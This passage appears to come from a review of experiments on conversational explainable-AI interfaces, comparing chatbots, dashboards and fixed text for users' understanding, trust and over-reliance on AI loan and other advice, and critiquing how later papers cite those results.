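| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% | 4.1 | 4.4 |

With both methods, the conversation group's test score rose by 12 percentage points more than the reading group's, or a little over half a question. People in the conversation group also found the explanations more useful and trusted them more. However, Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked pictures for which the better models had more sensible explanations, so the study doesn't show whether people would also come to trust misleading explanations.

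The Grad-CAM results show how much people's ratings of their own understanding can differ from their test performance. Before any conversation, participants chose the right model about four times out of five but rated their understanding near the middle of the scale.

The conversations also gave people information that the reading group never received. Participants asked 397 questions, or almost seven each. Of these, 85 were about basic concepts in machine learning, 95 about what explanation methods are and 91 about how they work. Only 16 were about how to read the picture. Several people thought Grad-CAM's heatmap showed the animals' temperature, and one asked whether the method needed a heat sensor. The expert could correct this mistake, but someone reading alone might never have noticed it. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of asking questions from the benefit of receiving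 more information.

The 316-person Explanation Navigator experiment by Xuan and colleagues has a similar problem, because the chatbots gave people information that the comparison group never saw. The table shows the share of all ten test questions that people answered correctly.

| Condition | Feature attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 61.5% | 49.2% |
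| Chatbot that also offers another explanation | 76.0% | 72.0% |

People with a chatbot did much better on tests of understanding, but they did not rate the explanation as significantly easier to understand. A study that relied only on that rating would have missed the improvement.

Both chatbots let people ask questions, so the difference between them comes from what the answers contained. This difference was 14.5 percentage points with attributions and almost 23 with curves. The rest of the improvement could come from asking questions or from reading warnings about the explanation's limits. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed a group that read the same warnings as fixed text.

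### When both versions hold the same answers

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024), participants learned to predict whether a model would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, occupation and investments. Two groups had access to the same answers. One group selected questions from a list and got the answers in a chat window, while the other received all the answers at once in a report.

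Participants practised on a series of cases. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the real prediction with the explanations, and then made a prediction for a slightly changed case. They took the final test without explanations. The analysis covered 107 people, 53 of whom had selected their own questions.

That group did significantly better on the final test (p = 0.004). The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from this group would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood, their confidence, or their scores on the tests during practice.

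Extra information can't explain this result, because the report contained every answer. People who selected questions may even have done better because they had less to read. But the researchers excluded 93 of the 200 people they recruited, some for justifying their final predictions with a detail added as a distraction. Someone who paid attention but misunderstood the model could make the same mistake, so this rule may have removed some of the people who had learned least.

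Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 people who improved most with 15 who didn't improve. Those who improved most selected more questions. They typically asked first which details mattered most, then what would happen if one of them changed. Both groups rated these what-if questions the least useful, so ratings may be a poor guide to which answers help. Motivation may also explain why the people who improved most asked more questions.

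Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, compared a conversational assistant to fixed questions and answers and found no significant difference. In this May 2026 experiment, 42 people with professional decision-making experience estimated how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour. They had help from a model that the researchers had trained on too little data so that it would make noticeable mistakes.

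Everyone saw plots of how each input, such as temperature or time of day, affected the model's estimate of the number of rentals. One group could also ask a language model about the plots, while the other could read prepared answers, based partly on common questions from an earlier test. Participants practised on 16 cases and learned the true number of rentals after each. They then made estimates for new cases without the help.

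| Measure | Assistant | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about how the model worked | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it went wrong | 34% | 31% |
| Average error of participants' estimates, in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |

The first two rows show tested understanding, and the third shows decision quality. Both groups made better estimates than the model, whose average error was 120.6. But the study had no group without help, so the practice cases alone may have caused this improvement.

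Kruschel and colleagues' sample is too small to support their argument that, because the differences are so small, a much larger study would probably find much the same. Their figures give a 95% confidence interval for the difference in average error that runs from about 10 rentals in the assistant's favour to about 15 against it. The results are therefore compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or some harm.

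Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (October 2026) compared a chat with a dashboard in a still smaller study, *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*. They adapted the Explainability Assistant, the tool built for energy forecasts, to a model that predicts heart disease. They recruited ten people and excluded five whose questionnaires showed signs of AI-written answers or other dishonest participation. The remaining five, who were healthcare professionals and students, used both the chat and the dashboard, which offered the same model and explanation methods.

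The clearest difference came when participants were asked which input contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the chat, but all five with the dashboard named the input that mattered most to the model overall, because the dashboard showed the overall ranking next to the patient's own. Clearer labels might have prevented this mistake without any conversation.

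The chat caused a different misunderstanding. When asked to describe the predictive model, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation. A small decision tree made the predictions. An applicant who made this mistake at the bank would think that the chatbot had refused the loan.

On a five-point scale, the median participant rated the chat two points higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and perceived understanding. Ratings for trust and willingness to use the tools again were about equal. All three interviewed participants wanted a tool that combined the two. With only five people, the study is more useful for finding design problems than for measuring the size of a benefit.

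The tool also limits what the study can show about follow-up questions. To protect patients' data, the tool never gives the language model the results of the explanation methods. If an answer names blood pressure as the main factor and the user then asks "What if it were lower?", the language model can't use that answer to work out what "it" refers to.

### Decisions and over-reliance

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied how people make decisions with an AI system's advice. In their experiment, 306 people each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time.

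Each of the five groups had about 61 participants. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. Two groups could get the same explanations by pressing buttons in a chatbot, and one group's chatbot also compared the model's reasons with those the participant had initially given. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4, a language model now several generations old.

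The table shows how often the final decision was correct and how people reacted when they had initially disagreed with the AI.

| Group | Final decision correct | Accepted the AI's advice when it was right | Kept their own decision when the AI was wrong | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Chatbot with buttons | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
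| Chatbot with buttons that compares reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

Every group with explanations over-relied on the AI more than the group without them. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot gave up a correct decision in 89% of cases on average, significantly more often than people with the dashboard. At the bank, for example, an employee might rightly think an applicant can repay, discuss the model's refusal with a chatbot and then refuse the loan.

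Yet the share of correct final decisions didn't differ significantly between groups. People with explanations followed the AI more often, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Someone who had always followed it would have got 70% right, more than any group's average. The harm from over-reliance therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. Over-reliance would matter more in a hospital where the AI's mistakes are rare but dangerous.

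The figures for over-reliance are also less precise than you would expect from the number of participants, because each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, and each one counted only if the person initially disagreed with it. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up comparison they had not preregistered.

They suggest that interactive explanations create an illusion of explanatory depth, where people believe they understand something better than they do. Consistent with this, participants who trusted the system more or reported understanding it better tended to over-rely on it more. But this correlation doesn't show that felt understanding caused the over-reliance, because people who are inclined to trust technology may score higher on all of these measures.

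### What the loan study found about understanding

The results of the loan study don't support the claims in its abstract that the conversational interface can lead to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Perceived understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two chatbots with buttons. Trust differed significantly on only one of three scales, and only between people who received explanations and people who didn't.

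He and colleagues tested understanding by comparing the three inputs each participant listed as most important with the ranking from SHAP. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the dashboard group and both groups with buttons, which did not differ from one another.

This is a questionable test of understanding, because participants listed the inputs that influenced their own decisions. An employee at the invented bank might know that the model gives missed payments the most weight but consider income more important. Listing income first would lower the employee's score, even though the employee understood the model.

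Some later papers repeat the claim in the abstract. Kruschel and colleagues cite the loan study, the TalkToModel study and the study by Mindlin and colleagues as evidence of "higher objective understanding and trust than static interfaces". Mindlin's experiment supports the claim about understanding, but the loan study found no improvement with buttons and a worse result with GPT-4.

They also cite the loan study as evidence of greater satisfaction and faster access to information. But participants who used a chatbot did not rate the explanations significantly higher, and they spent 45 to 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 minutes for the dashboard group. The paper by Kruschel and colleagues does report the over-reliance correctly.

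*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites the loan study and an earlier one for the more cautious claim that conversational explanations can increase "perceived understanding and trust". The loan study doesn't show that conversation has this effect either, since the dashboard did about as well. The study did find a risk of over-reliance, as the paper says.

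### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared conversation with different alternatives.

| Study | What the fixed version or dashboard offered | What answered questions | Effect on tested understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One explanation to read | A human expert | Better |
| Xuan and colleagues | One explanation and a short description | A language model | Much better |
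| Mindlin and colleagues | All the answers in one report | Prepared answers | Better |
| He and colleagues, buttons | The same explanation methods | Prepared answers | No significant difference |
| He and colleagues, GPT-4 | The same explanation methods | A language model | Worse, on a questionable measure |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Prepared questions and answers | A language model | No significant difference |
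| Barbu and colleagues | The same explanation methods | A language model | Better on one question, with five people |

The first two studies both found clear improvements, but their comparison groups received much less information. When the comparison group received similar information, the results were mixed. The experiment by Mindlin and colleagues is the main evidence that interaction can help even then, but its comparison group had to read a long report. A dashboard, like a chatbot, lets people look at one explanation at a time, which may be why the chatbot with buttons had no clear advantage over the dashboard in the loan study.

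The tests also differed. For most of the questions Xuan and colleagues asked, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", which is what their chatbot was designed to teach. A large improvement is more likely on such a test than on one about the model's behaviour in general.

None of the studies compared a human and a machine that had the same information. The human expert could recognise an unexpected mistake, such as the belief that a heatmap shows temperature. But a language model also taught people a great deal in the study by Xuan and colleagues. The GPT-4 chatbot's poor results therefore don't mean that software can't answer follow-up questions well. What people are told about an explanation's limits may matter more than whether a human or a machine tells them.

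People can benefit from follow-up questions only if they ask them. Xuan and colleagues required participants to ask at least ten questions in total, and participants asked roughly 12, so the results are about people who had to ask. Kruschel and colleagues did not require any questions and found that participants made only modest use of the help. The loan study required participants to view at least two kinds of explanation for each application. Someone refused a loan does not have to ask anything but has more at stake than these participants, and could ask many questions or none.

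Long sessions may have tired people out. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues took 14 minutes on average, and the one by Mindlin and colleagues took a median of 26. In contrast, people spent 74 minutes on the bicycle task and about an hour with the GPT-4 chatbot. The longer studies also had different tasks, so fatigue is only a possible explanation.

Prior knowledge probably matters too. Many of the people who talked to a human expert needed to learn what a model or an explanation method was. In the bicycle study, everyone first completed a tutorial on reading the plots, which may have answered the questions they would otherwise have asked. In the healthcare study, the participant with the most clinical experience rated the chat and the dashboard the same, while the others found the chat easier. None of these studies was designed to compare beginners with experts.

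### Separating follow-up questions from extra information

No study here isolates the effect of being able to follow up. Mindlin and colleagues come closest, because both of their groups had access to the same answers. But people who selected questions also saw less text at a time and could skip what didn't interest them. Either difference could explain their better scores, rather than being able to choose a question after reading the previous answer.

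An experiment could separate these effects by pairing participants. One person in each pair might ask the bank's tool three questions about a refusal. The other would read the same questions and answers, in the same order and at the same pace, but couldn't ask anything. Both would then take the same test without the tool. If the people who asked did better across many pairs, the extra information couldn't explain the difference.

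A third group would choose three questions from a list before seeing any answers, while the first group would choose from the same list one at a time, reading each answer before choosing again. Both groups would select their own questions and read the same amount. But only the first group could learn that missed payments lowered the score most and use that answer to decide to ask whether clearing them would be enough.
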